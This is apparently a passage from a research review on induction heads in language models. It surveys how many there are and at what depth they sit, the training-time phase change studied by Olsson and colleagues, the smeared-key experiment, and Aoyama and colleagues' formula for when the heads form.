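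Ablation gives a less arbitrary way to choose a cut-off. Xu removed every head above a cut-off and lowered it until removing more heads made no difference. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on the test was 4.05%. Removing the 3 heads with ratios of at least 50 reduced it to 0.25%, removing the 6 with at least 30 reduced it to 0.05%, and removing the 11 with at least 10 reduced it to zero. In OLMo 1B, removing 2 heads with ratios of at least 100 had the full effect. In OLMoE, the same 4 heads met the cut-offs of both 30 and 50, so its count is fairly robust. Pythia 1B has 3, 6 or 11 induction heads, depending on how much a head must contribute to count as one.

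These accuracies are very low, perhaps partly because of the test. Only one token matches before the target, so a head like GPT-2 Small's 5.1, which needs two, would barely respond. When Xu removed 11 randomly chosen heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B as a control, accuracy rose from its normal 4% to 36.05%. Eight more random choices averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could not find an explanation. Pythia 1B can evidently copy much better than its normal accuracy suggests, so the test is a poor measure of how much the three or eleven heads contribute to its copying ability.

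The way of labelling heads can matter as much as the cut-off. Xu first labelled each head by its strongest attention pattern, and only one of the 80 top-ranked heads in Pythia 410M was labelled an induction head. Xu then screened all 384 heads for induction alone and found 11. The first method had labelled head 14 in layer 11 a "first token" head because its ratio was 287 for attending to the first token and 124 for induction. Removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test.

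Some studies take a fixed number of top-scoring heads instead of using a cut-off. The SLAM-ASR study does this, and so does *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, which ranks heads separately on speech and text tokens. This is a reasonable way to choose heads for an ablation, but it cannot show how many induction heads a model has, because the researchers decide how many heads to select.

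### The census

Several researchers have surveyed existing models. Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covers about 40 open models, including some small ones that he trained for interpretability research. It shows each model as a grid of heads, each coloured by its prefix-matching score. The mosaic is the widest survey of induction heads, but it does not test for copying or list the number of induction heads in each model.

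*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B by a measure that does not use induction scores. Four induction heads still ranked in the top fifteen, including the model's strongest, which has an induction score of 0.94. In Gemma 7B, the Penzai tutorial found about six heads that clearly attended to the correct digit.

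Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, tests the whole model for induction. The method shows a model the same 64 random tokens twice, shrinks the input vector of one token by 5%, and measures how much the vectors at all later positions change in each layer. This shows at what depth induction appears, but not which heads produce it.

In the table, layer numbers start at zero, so layer 8 of 12 is the ninth.

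| Model | Size | Test | Heads found | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attention-only | 1–6 layers, 12 heads each | Repeated random tokens, both scores | None with one layer; present in all others, no count | Last layer | Olsson and colleagues |
| Anthropic, small with MLPs | 1–6 layers, 12 heads each | Same | None with one layer; present in all others, no count | Mostly second-to-last layer in the 5- and 6-layer models | Olsson and colleagues |
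| Anthropic, full-scale | 13 million to 13 billion parameters; 32 to 1,600 heads | Same | Present in all six, no count | Mostly before halfway in the 24- and 40-layer models | Olsson and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo-2.7B | 1.5 and 2.7 billion | Repeated paragraph, attention and logit attribution | One example named in each | Mostly from mid-depth; examples in layer 21 of 48 and 12 of 32 | Lieberum, in Olsson and colleagues |
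| About 40 open models | Various | Repeated random tokens, attention only | Grids of scores, no counts | Visible in the grids | *Induction Mosaic* |
| GPT-2 124M (retrained) | 144 heads | Selectivity | 3 to 6 | Layers 7 and 8 of 12 | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Pythia 160M | 144 heads | Selectivity | 2 | Layers 5 and 8 of 12 | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Pythia 410M | 384 heads | Selectivity ≥ 50 | 11 | Examples in layers 7, 8 and 11 of 24 | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
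| Pythia 1B | 128 heads | Selectivity ≥ 50 | 3 | Layers 4 and 7 of 16 | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| OLMo 1B | 256 heads | Selectivity ≥ 50 | 3 | Layers 2, 4 and 12 of 16 | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 256 heads | Selectivity ≥ 50 | 4 | Layers 5, 7, 9 and 12 of 16 | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 heads | Top 5% on both scores | 7 | Not reported | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |
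| Gemma-2-2B | 208 heads | Induction score | 4 named | Layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of 26 | *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* |
| Gemma 7B | 448 heads | Repeated digits, attention only | About 6 | Candidates in layers 5, 14, 20 and 21 of 28 | Penzai |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Undisclosed | Attention on ordinary text | No count | All layers | Luger and colleagues |

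Xu's "GPT-2 124M" has GPT-2's architecture, but it was trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's training code, on a different web dataset from OpenAI's model. The number of induction heads reported for it varies within the preprint. Ablation confirmed three heads individually, five heads have a ratio of at least 50 in one comparison, and another passage gives six.

Every model in the table has at least one head that passes its test, except the one-layer models, which cannot implement the circuit. In no model do more than about 4% of the heads pass. Xu concludes that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads, since it stays between 3 and 11 from 124 million parameters up to about a billion. The evidence is thin because the count depends on the cut-off, ranging from 3 to 6 for GPT-2 124M and from 3 to 11 for Pythia 1B. Results from the larger Llama and Gemma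 models cannot confirm or refute the conclusion, because the tests were different and the Llama study's percentile rule limits the count in advance.

Averages over all heads are even harder to interpret, because induction heads are so few that they raise the average only slightly. In a model with 256 heads, three heads at 0.9 and the rest at the chance level of 0.014 would give an average of about 0.024, and more than half of that would come from heads that do no induction. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared induction scores in models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and found the highest average in Mistral and the lowest in Qwen. Qwen's lower average is compatible with equally strong induction heads. The study also compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. Scores in Gemma's later layers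 were higher after this training, while Mistral and Llama scored higher before it.

Heads with high induction scores are not necessarily the ones a model uses for a particular copying task. *The Readout Shortcut* compared the 20 heads with the highest induction scores in three small models with the 20 that mattered most for copying numbers in arithmetic. The two sets shared 7 heads in Gemma and 5 in Llama, but only 2 in Qwen, close to the overlap expected by chance.

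### Depth

In Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models, the induction heads formed in the last layer, but in their larger models most were in the first half of the network. The three that Xu found in Pythia 1B are also fairly early, in layers 4 and 7 of 16. In Gemma 7B, however, all four heads that the model relied on to copy digits are in layers 20 and 21 of 28. Bansal and colleagues found induction heads clustered in the middle and later layers of OPT-66B, whereas *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* found that their position varied widely across its four model families.

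The circuit requires only that a previous-token head come before the induction head, which only loosely constrains the layers where they appear. In Xu's data, Pythia 1B's sharpest previous-token head is in layer 3, directly before the first induction head in layer 4. OLMo 1B's sharpest is in layer 11, too late to help the induction heads in layers 2 and 4. If those induction heads use the standard circuit, they must rely on weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1.

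Xu also tested whether the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. Removing the 8 or 9 most selective previous-token heads reduced accuracy on the induction test from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. These drops are expected under K-composition but not under pointer arithmetic, though K-composition was already the likelier mechanism because all three models use rotary embeddings. Two problems with the controls weaken this evidence. In OLMoE, removing random heads also cut accuracy, to 1.30%. The preprint also lists identical control results for this experiment and for the removal of the induction heads, although the two sets of heads are mostly in different layers, so at least one of the controls probably does not match the heads it is meant to control for.

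Luick's perturbations give an independent check on the depth at which induction happens. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, changing one token had its largest effect 64 positions later, at the second copy of the same token. Deeper in the model, the largest effect was 63 positions later, just before the second copy, where the model has to predict the token. The shift therefore marks the start of induction. It took place mainly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26, which contain two of the four induction heads from the *Attention Mean Fields* ranking. Attention also added a noticeable jump in layer 22, where the fourth head is. In GPT-2 XL, the shift was smooth and ran from about layer 15 to layer 30 of 48, a range that includes Lieberum's head in layer 21. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest effect moved back and forth several times in the early layers before it settled.

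Across all layers of Gemma-2-2B, MLP layers contributed nearly as much to this signal as attention layers did. MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so they must be processing information that attention heads have moved. A list of induction heads therefore covers only part of how a large model continues a repeated sequence.

A head's depth may also be related to what it matches. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model does not fit this neatly, because its translation head is in layer 7 of 40 and its literal copying head is in layer 21. A third head, which matched lines of text by their pattern, would help settle the question, but Olsson and colleagues place it in layer 8 in one passage and layer 26 in another.

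In Gemma 7B, the heads that matter for copying digits are close together and can substitute for one another. Penzai disabled heads by making them attend only to the start marker. Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads badly damaged the model's ability to repeat digits. Disabling the four heads in layers 20 and 21 together made the model fail, and restoring any one of them made it succeed again. Disabling the same ten heads had very little effect on a list of countries and capitals or on ordinary sentences with repeated phrases, which suggests that Gemma 7B repeats those by other means.

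### Gaps in the coverage

The models with published head counts are mostly small and old by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the largest model in the table with a count under both halves of the definition. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model passed the same kind of test, but the researchers reported no head count. They also ran no ablations on it, explaining that the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than the size of the model. Luger and colleagues report where induction heads occur in Claude Haiku 3.5 but not how many there are. Their tool has a public demonstration on Google's Gemma 3 1B, but they report no findings about induction in that model.

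OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model in the table, and its control experiment was the least convincing of Xu's three. All the models in the table learned mainly from text. The two speech studies test language models that also take in audio, so they do not show whether a transformer trained on something other than language would develop induction heads. Transformers trained on DNA or protein sequences would be a good test, because their vocabularies can be as small as four letters. A single matching letter would then barely help predict the next one, so an induction head would have to match a long prefix to be useful. The standard test would also need a different baseline, because a random sequence of 50 letters drawn from a four-letter vocabulary contains many accidental repeats.

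## The phase change in training

Head counts from finished models do not show when or how the heads formed. Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads form suddenly, early in training, and together with a jump in in-context learning. Their work on this started with a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, had the idea of checking which predictions changed most across the bump, which led him to in-context learning. The team then looked for the same bump in models of other sizes and designs.

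### Design of the study

The study covers 34 models. Twelve are small models, with and without MLP layers, and six are larger models that Olsson and colleagues call full-scale. Another twelve are a second set of the small models, trained only on internet books, and the remaining four belong to the smeared-key experiment. Anthropic trained each model only once.

The small models trained for 10,000 updates of about a million tokens each, or about 10 billion tokens in total. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 updates, for a total of 200. They saved the full-scale models at every power of two from 32 to 131,072 updates and once or twice more at the end, which gave 14 checkpoints for the largest model and 15 for each of the others.

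They ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens to get its in-context learning score. They also recorded the loss on one token from each text, the same token for every model, which gave a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different tokens, and these lists show the difference. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the lists vary most. Plotted along the top two directions, each checkpoint is a point and each training run is a path.

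The researchers also scored heads for prefix matching at every checkpoint, using 25 random tokens shown four times in a row so that the score does not depend on natural text.

### What changes together

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score is below 0.15 nats at first, then climbs early in training to about 0.4 nats and stays there. Olsson and colleagues report that this climb accounts for more than 75% of the final score, which implies that the score was below 0.1 nats when the climb began. Before the climb, the loss at successive tokens of a text largely stops falling around the 50th token, but afterwards it keeps falling well past that point.

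Three other things happen in the same stretch of training:

- Some heads' prefix-matching scores rise abruptly, which means that induction heads form.
- The loss curve has a bump. A loss curve normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster. This is the only place in the whole run where that happens.
- The model's path on the map of per-token losses turns sharply.

Although the bump is small, it means that the model's predictions changed on a lot of ordinary text, because the loss curve averages over a great many tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning an ability such as arithmetic would barely change the curve. When they compared predictions from before and after the bump, most of the differences were on tokens that repeated something earlier in the text, as in the *Harry Potter* paragraph.

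One-layer models cannot form induction heads. Their in-context learning score never develops much, their loss curve has no bump, and their path doesn't turn. The loss curves of small models first separate from that of a one-layer model at the bump. Earlier research on scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, had found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same law as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think the missing induction heads may be the reason.

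These coincidences are not all independent. The researchers chose the boundaries of the phase change from the slope of the in-context learning score, so the score was bound to jump inside them. The loss curve and the path on the map are also computed from losses on natural text, as the score is, and a big improvement on repeated text would move all three. Only the prefix-matching score comes from a different test. So the main finding is that the model's predictions on repeated text improve at the same time as heads that can copy repeated text form.

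Olsson and colleagues also measured how fast the loss falls for each proportional increase in training. It falls faster in large models than in small ones before the phase change, and faster in small ones afterwards. There is no agreed explanation for this reversal.

### The window

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but at about 1 to 3 billion when describing the small models. These ranges overlap by only half a billion tokens, so the models share "the same window" only loosely. The phrase is more accurate within one model, where the curves for heads, score and loss have the same time axis.

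The change looks more sudden in a longer run. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is about 1–2% of a large model's training. In a small model, whose training stops at 10 billion tokens, it would be a quarter of the run and would last about 2,400 updates.

A scheduled change in the training settings could also have caused everything at once, and two such changes came near the window. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, increased gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, dropped at update 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens. This drop left a slight kink in every small model's loss curve at exactly the same point, well after the phase change was over, so Olsson and colleagues reasonably dismiss it as the cause.

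The learning rate is harder to rule out, because it was still rising when the phase change began in the small models. It cannot be the whole cause, since the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, but it could affect when the change happens in deeper models.

### The smeared-key experiment

The evidence described so far comes from observing training runs. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, then checked whether the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted too.

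The smeared-key architecture does some of the previous-token head's work inside a single layer, by mixing each key with the one before it:

```
k'_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)
```

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and k'_j is the key that the head uses instead. Each head learns its own α, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) = 1, the head is an ordinary one, and when σ(α) = 0, its key at each position is the key of the preceding token. The key at the first position and all the values stay the same.

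Suppose the text is 7, 402, 91, 55, 402, and a head's query for 402 scores 6 against the key of 402 and 0 against every other key. The head should attend to 91.

| σ(α) | Score at 91 | Score at each 402 | Attention to 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 0 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 99% |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the copies of 402. As the mixture shifts towards the preceding token, the attention moves to 91. The value at that position is still the value of 91, so a head that copies what it attends to will predict the right token using only one layer.

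If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If they are only one of several important mechanisms, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results fit the first prediction. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model that Anthropic trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Olsson and colleagues write that the improvement comes earlier in "two-layer and larger models", and Barez and colleagues also say it comes earlier in deeper models. But the study presents smeared-key models with only one and two layers, so it contains no direct evidence about deeper ones.

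Barez and colleagues explain why it is useful to intervene on how a mechanism forms. Removing a head from a finished model can show that the model needs it at that point in training, but not that the model gained the ability because the head formed. In the smeared-key experiment, the ability arrived earlier when the heads were easier to form, which is much closer to showing cause.

A one-layer model with smeared keys goes through the phase change even though it has no other attention layer to combine with. This also weakens an alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues suggest, in which the phase change might be the moment when a model learns to combine its layers, making induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

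However, smeared keys help with more than induction. They let any head choose where to attend based on two neighbouring tokens, so a head could, for example, look for a particular two-word phrase. Some of the one-layer model's improvement may come from such heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may well have other mechanisms. They rate this experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

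### Cautions about the evidence

For large models, the evidence from co-occurrence is only correlational. Anthropic did not remove heads from the full-scale models, and the smeared-key models are all small. The large models' checkpoints are also far apart. Update 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, and in the four smaller full-scale models the next two checkpoints come at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. The gaps are wider in the two largest models, where each update used more tokens after update 2,048. The small models have almost 50 checkpoints in a window of that length. Two changes that happen between the same two checkpoints will look simultaneous even if one came well before the other, and Olsson and colleagues say that co-occurrence is weaker evidence with only 15 points in time.

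Other mechanisms may also form in the same window. A large model has many more heads than a small one, so its heads can read from earlier heads in more ways. If all of these mechanisms form together, non-induction heads could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do above some model size. Olsson and colleagues call this the most compelling alternative they see. More recent work makes it more plausible. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which induction heads and heads that follow syntax could specialise during the same stretch of training. If so, timing alone can't separate their contributions.

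The phase change could also be an accident of the training data. Olsson and colleagues note that, outside the experiments with other datasets, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text somewhere around the third billion tokens could have set off the change in every model. This is unlikely, mainly because the phase change developed in the same way when Anthropic trained the small attention-only models and the small models with MLPs on internet books alone. The full-scale models, according to the description of their training, also used an improved version of the original mixture, so their text probably differed slightly from that of the small models.

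Training each model only once doesn't show how much the result varies by chance. If two models of different depths both go through the phase change, that is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one lucky starting point, but the two runs are not repeats of the same experiment. Redwood Research reported that induction heads formed reliably in its own two-layer models. For language models more generally, Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of runs with different random starting weights, in which abilities mostly appeared at similar stages but some runs differed substantially.

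### The near-constant score

After the phase change, the in-context learning score is about the same at every model size and stays about the same with further training. This is strange, because almost everything else about a language model improves with size and training. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the scores were similar because of their choice to measure at the 50th and 500th tokens, but the scores still differed only slightly between models when they measured from other positions to the end of an 8,192-token text.

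Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of the context, perhaps because they store more knowledge about the world and depend less on the text. After that, loss falls by about the same amount in all the models. Around the 100th token, it even falls slightly faster in small models, which Olsson and colleagues attribute to large models having already made the easy gains.

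The same reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 nats between the two positions, and a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both score 0.4, but the small model has cut its loss by 10% and the large one by 15%. Olsson and colleagues think this makes the constancy strange rather than shocking, but they do not know why larger models' greater ability should balance the greater difficulty so exactly.

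The score would also stay flat if a model gained new mechanisms for in-context learning late in training, as long as its predictions at the 50th token improved by the same amount. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

### How abrupt the change is

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, also found that the public checkpoints of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters were too sparse between updates 1,000 and 10,000 to show how induction formed. They trained the model again from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 100 updates for the first 20,000. They used the same collection of text as the original Pythia but in a different order, which makes the run independent.

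At each checkpoint, researchers generated many slightly altered copies of the model's weights that still predicted ordinary text reasonably well. They then recorded how well each copy predicted random sequences whose second half repeated the first. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together across the copies, the model probably predicts both in the same way. No two sequences shared any tokens, so shared vocabulary could not cause correlations between them.

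The correlation between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the correlation between the random first halves hardly changed. The prefix-matching scores of a few heads began to rise just before the correlation did, which is the order to expect if those heads cause the improvement. The other heads stayed inactive. These results also reproduce a sudden change in a model from a different maker, trained on text in a different order.

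The phase change is less distinct on ordinary text. In the public Pythia checkpoints, Lee and colleagues applied a similar measure to tokens that continue a repeated pair. The measure first shifted at about update 128, kept strengthening for some 30,000 updates and then declined. This curve probably mixes several kinds of learning, because repeated pairs in real text are often common phrases that a model can also learn to predict in other ways, whereas predicting the second half of a repeated random sequence depends almost entirely on literal copying.

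In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with three million parameters for 15,000 updates and described its induction circuit as emerging gradually. Induction heads appeared at about update 7,000, and the strongest head's score peaked at about 9,000. That rise took about 2,000 updates, roughly as long as the change that Olsson and colleagues call abrupt. The curves may be more alike than the two descriptions suggest, although an update may not contain the same number of tokens in both studies.

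According to Barez and colleagues, Singh and others found in 2024 that many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually in controlled settings. The heads' contributions are largely additive, and the sharp change appears only in their total. A sharp change in the whole model therefore doesn't show that any particular head changed sharply.

The choice of measure can also make smooth learning look sudden. In a dispute that Barez and colleagues describe, Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that some reported jumps in ability come from measures such as exact-match accuracy, which gives no credit for a near miss. The in-context learning score doesn't have this problem, because the loss falls with every small improvement in the probability of the right token. Its jump must therefore reflect a real change in the model's predictions.

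The weights underneath could still be changing steadily, because a head's attention does not grow in proportion to its match score. Take a head that chooses among 100 positions, where 99 have a score of 0 and the right one has a score that training slowly increases:

| Score of the right position | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to it | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

The attention score rises by the same amount at every step, but most of the rise in attention happens while the score is between 2 and 6. If an induction head's weights improved at a constant rate, its prefix-matching score would stay near zero for a while, climb quickly and then level off.

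## What sets the moment of formation

The 2022 window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggests that induction heads form at a similar point in every model when training is measured in tokens. Models that form them after the same number of tokens can differ in the number of updates, and vice versa, because one update used about a million tokens in Anthropic's small models and 2.1 million in Pythia.

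### Pythia

EleutherAI used the same number of tokens per update for every size of Pythia model, which makes the models well suited to testing whether size matters. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked induction heads through the checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, the heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

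Tigges and colleagues scored only the heads that helped each model do two simple tasks, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They added up these heads' induction scores and scaled each model's total over its checkpoints. The resulting curves show when induction developed in each model, but not how strong it was compared with other models.

The agreement between sizes is also only as precise as the spacing of the checkpoints allows. EleutherAI saved Pythia after 512 updates (1.07 billion tokens), after 1,000 (2.1 billion) and then every 1,000 updates. Two models could form their induction heads nearly 2 billion tokens apart, between the same two checkpoints, and still seem to form them at the same time.

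Xu gives figures for one model, Pythia 1B. The table shows the selectivity ratio, which is about 1 for a head that spreads its attention evenly.

| Updates | Tokens (billions) | Selectivity | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.2 | Head 4 of layer 4 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 3.9 | Head 4 of layer 4 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 125 | Best head in the model |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 172 | Head 4 of layer 4 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 182 | Head 4 of layer 4 |

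Head 4 of layer 4 is the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B. Measurements of that head only place its rise within a window of 5 billion tokens. A separate measurement in the same preprint, at update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), narrows the window a lot. By then, the best head's selectivity was already about 70% of what the best head would reach at the end of training. So Pythia 1B got most of its induction ability in fewer than 500 updates, which agrees with what Tigges and colleagues found.

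Xu also looked for an earlier sign of formation using the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a head's output uses across many prompts. For head 4 of layer 4, this ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and Xu concludes that it signalled formation about twelve times earlier, in tokens, than the selectivity ratio. That comparison assumes the head passed the selectivity cut-off at 6.3 billion tokens. If the head was already the best at update 1,000, the lead shrinks to a factor of four at most. The participation ratio also fell by half before rising again, and Xu notes that it indicates specialised computation, not specifically induction.

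The smallest Pythia model may be an exception. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* placed the emergence window at updates 1,400 to 1,500, or about 3 billion tokens, in experiments that mostly used the 14-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues did not study a model that small.

### OLMo and OLMoE

The public checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMoE start too late to show when their induction heads began to form. OLMo's first is at 2 billion tokens, and Xu's accounts of it conflict. In one table, one of the three final induction heads is above the cut-off at that checkpoint, and two are above it at 10 billion. Elsewhere Xu says that induction first appears at about 10 billion. The table is probably right, because Xu also reports that the first set of heads overlapped with the final three by one third and that none of them dropped out, which implies that the first set contained one head.

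Xu also records when each model first had three heads above the cut-off, which was after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures don't show that Pythia learned induction three or four times as fast. OLMoE's first public checkpoint already has at least five such heads, so its figure is only an upper limit. OLMo never had more than three, so its figure marks when the last of its heads first crossed the cut-off.

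According to Xu, Pythia and OLMo differ in training text (The Pile and DCLM), while OLMo and OLMoE differ only in architecture, so the comparison separates the effects of text and architecture. But the training runs differ in other ways. For example, Xu's list of checkpoints implies about 2.1 million tokens per update for OLMo and 4.2 million for OLMoE. The comparison also includes only one training run of each model.

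In the three models, induction heads form well before attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Sinks made up half of all heads by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and by 419 billion in OLMoE. Xu estimates that sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction heads, but the ratio could be much larger, since OLMoE's induction heads may have formed long before its first checkpoint. In OLMo, the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the checkpoints are 70,000 updates apart.

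### A formula for the emergence point

Public checkpoints cannot show what would have happened under other training settings, so Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained their own models for *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Most were GPT-2-style models with two layers and 50 million parameters, and each was trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The researchers varied the batch size (the number of texts in each update) and the context size (the number of tokens in each text).

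One study dated the formation of induction heads by fitting three straight segments to the best head's prefix-matching score over training: a flat start, a climb and a plateau. The emergence point is where the flat start meets the climb. It marks the beginning of the process, so it comes earlier than when a head passes a cut-off.

They then fitted a formula to 35 models, including larger GPT-2-style models and six from Pythia. With B for batch size and C for context size, it is

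```
tokens to emergence  = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38
updates to emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)
```

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, it is multiplied by 16^0.63, which is 5.7, and 1,024^0.38, which is 13.9. This puts formation at about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Pythia used batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the two factors are 78.8 and 18.1, and formation comes at about 0.82 billion tokens, or 390 updates. That fits Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, whose best head attended to the right token less than chance at 256 updates and slightly more than chance at 512.

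The exponents show that the moment of formation depends on both the number of tokens and the number of updates. If it depended only on tokens, both exponents in the first line would be 0, and if it depended only on updates, both would be 1. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. Larger updates therefore contribute more to formation than small ones, but less than in proportion to their size.

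Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with two more random starting points each. The table compares the formula with the average of each setting's three runs, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Batch × context | Updates observed | Tokens observed (millions) | Tokens by formula (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 21 | 16 |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 28 | 27 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 | 46 |
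| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 | 60 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 127 | 170 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 426 | 407 |

Models of the same size trained on the same text began to form induction heads after between 21 and 426 million tokens. Chance had much less effect, with a standard deviation between runs of about 2% to 16%. This measurement helps fill a gap in the Anthropic study, which trained each model only once.

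Model size made no significant difference. Its exponent in the regression was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. This interval allows a model ten times larger to need anything from 26% fewer to 33% more updates, so the result is better described as a small effect at most. The evidence is also weaker for large models, because only Pythia models had more than 350 million parameters, and they all used a single combination of batch and context size that no other model shared. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the smallest, although Aoyama and colleagues claim a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

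The correlation between predicted and observed tokens is .986, but this overstates how well the formula predicts. Both token counts include tokens per update as a factor, which varies about 4,000-fold between the models, so even a fairly poor formula would give a strong correlation. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the updates for the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still good for two variables.

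The fitted constants also depend on whether emergence is defined as the point when a head starts to attend to the right place or the point when the model starts to copy correctly. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the first definition puts emergence at about 46 million tokens and the second at about 150 million, so the head learns to find the right token well before the model ranks it first.

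### Applying the formula elsewhere

Each update in Anthropic's small models used about a million tokens. If that was 128 texts of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives an emergence point of 0.37 billion tokens, and if it was 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens, 0.63 billion. Olsson and colleagues placed the start of the phase change at about 1 billion tokens in these models and at 2.5 billion in their general description, so the formula's estimate is too early by a factor of 1.6 to 7.

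Part of the gap arises because Olsson and colleagues dated the change from the slope of the in-context learning score, not from the first rise in attention. The learning rate is another likely cause. In Anthropic's models it rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so at 0.37 billion tokens it would have been about a quarter of its final value. Aoyama and colleagues reached the full learning rate after 1% of training, or 10 million tokens.

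The formula may also fail for large updates. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should have cut the number of updates by 35%, but in the repeated runs it fell by only 11%. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 should have cut it by 40%, but it fell by only 16%. If the number of updates stops falling at about 800, Anthropic's small models would start forming induction heads at about 0.84 billion tokens, close to the observed 1 billion. Pythia would start at about 1.7 billion, though Pythia 1B seems to have started a little earlier.

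Aoyama and colleagues expect the benefit of adding text to an update to level off once there is enough for a reliable estimate of how the weights should change. They also saw signs that very long contexts delay the formation of induction heads, perhaps because the right token is farther away and has more competitors. They describe work by Zucchet and others in which longer contexts delayed learning on an artificial recall task. If the same thing happens in language models, the formula applies only to training with contexts short enough that the benefit of extra text outweighs the harder search.

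The public checkpoints of OLMo and OLMoE don't show when their induction heads began to form, but the formula gives an estimate. If both models were trained on sequences of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the estimate is 0.7 to 0.8 billion training tokens for OLMo and 1.1 to 1.3 billion for OLMoE. Even if the true figures are twice as high, OLMoE's induction heads began to form long before its first public checkpoint.

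Induction heads form at a similar point in training in models that share a batch size, a context size and probably a learning-rate schedule. The Pythia models share these by design, so their induction heads form at a similar point across model sizes. Induction heads form after a few billion tokens in both Pythia and Anthropic's models, partly because both developers happened to use one to two million tokens per update.

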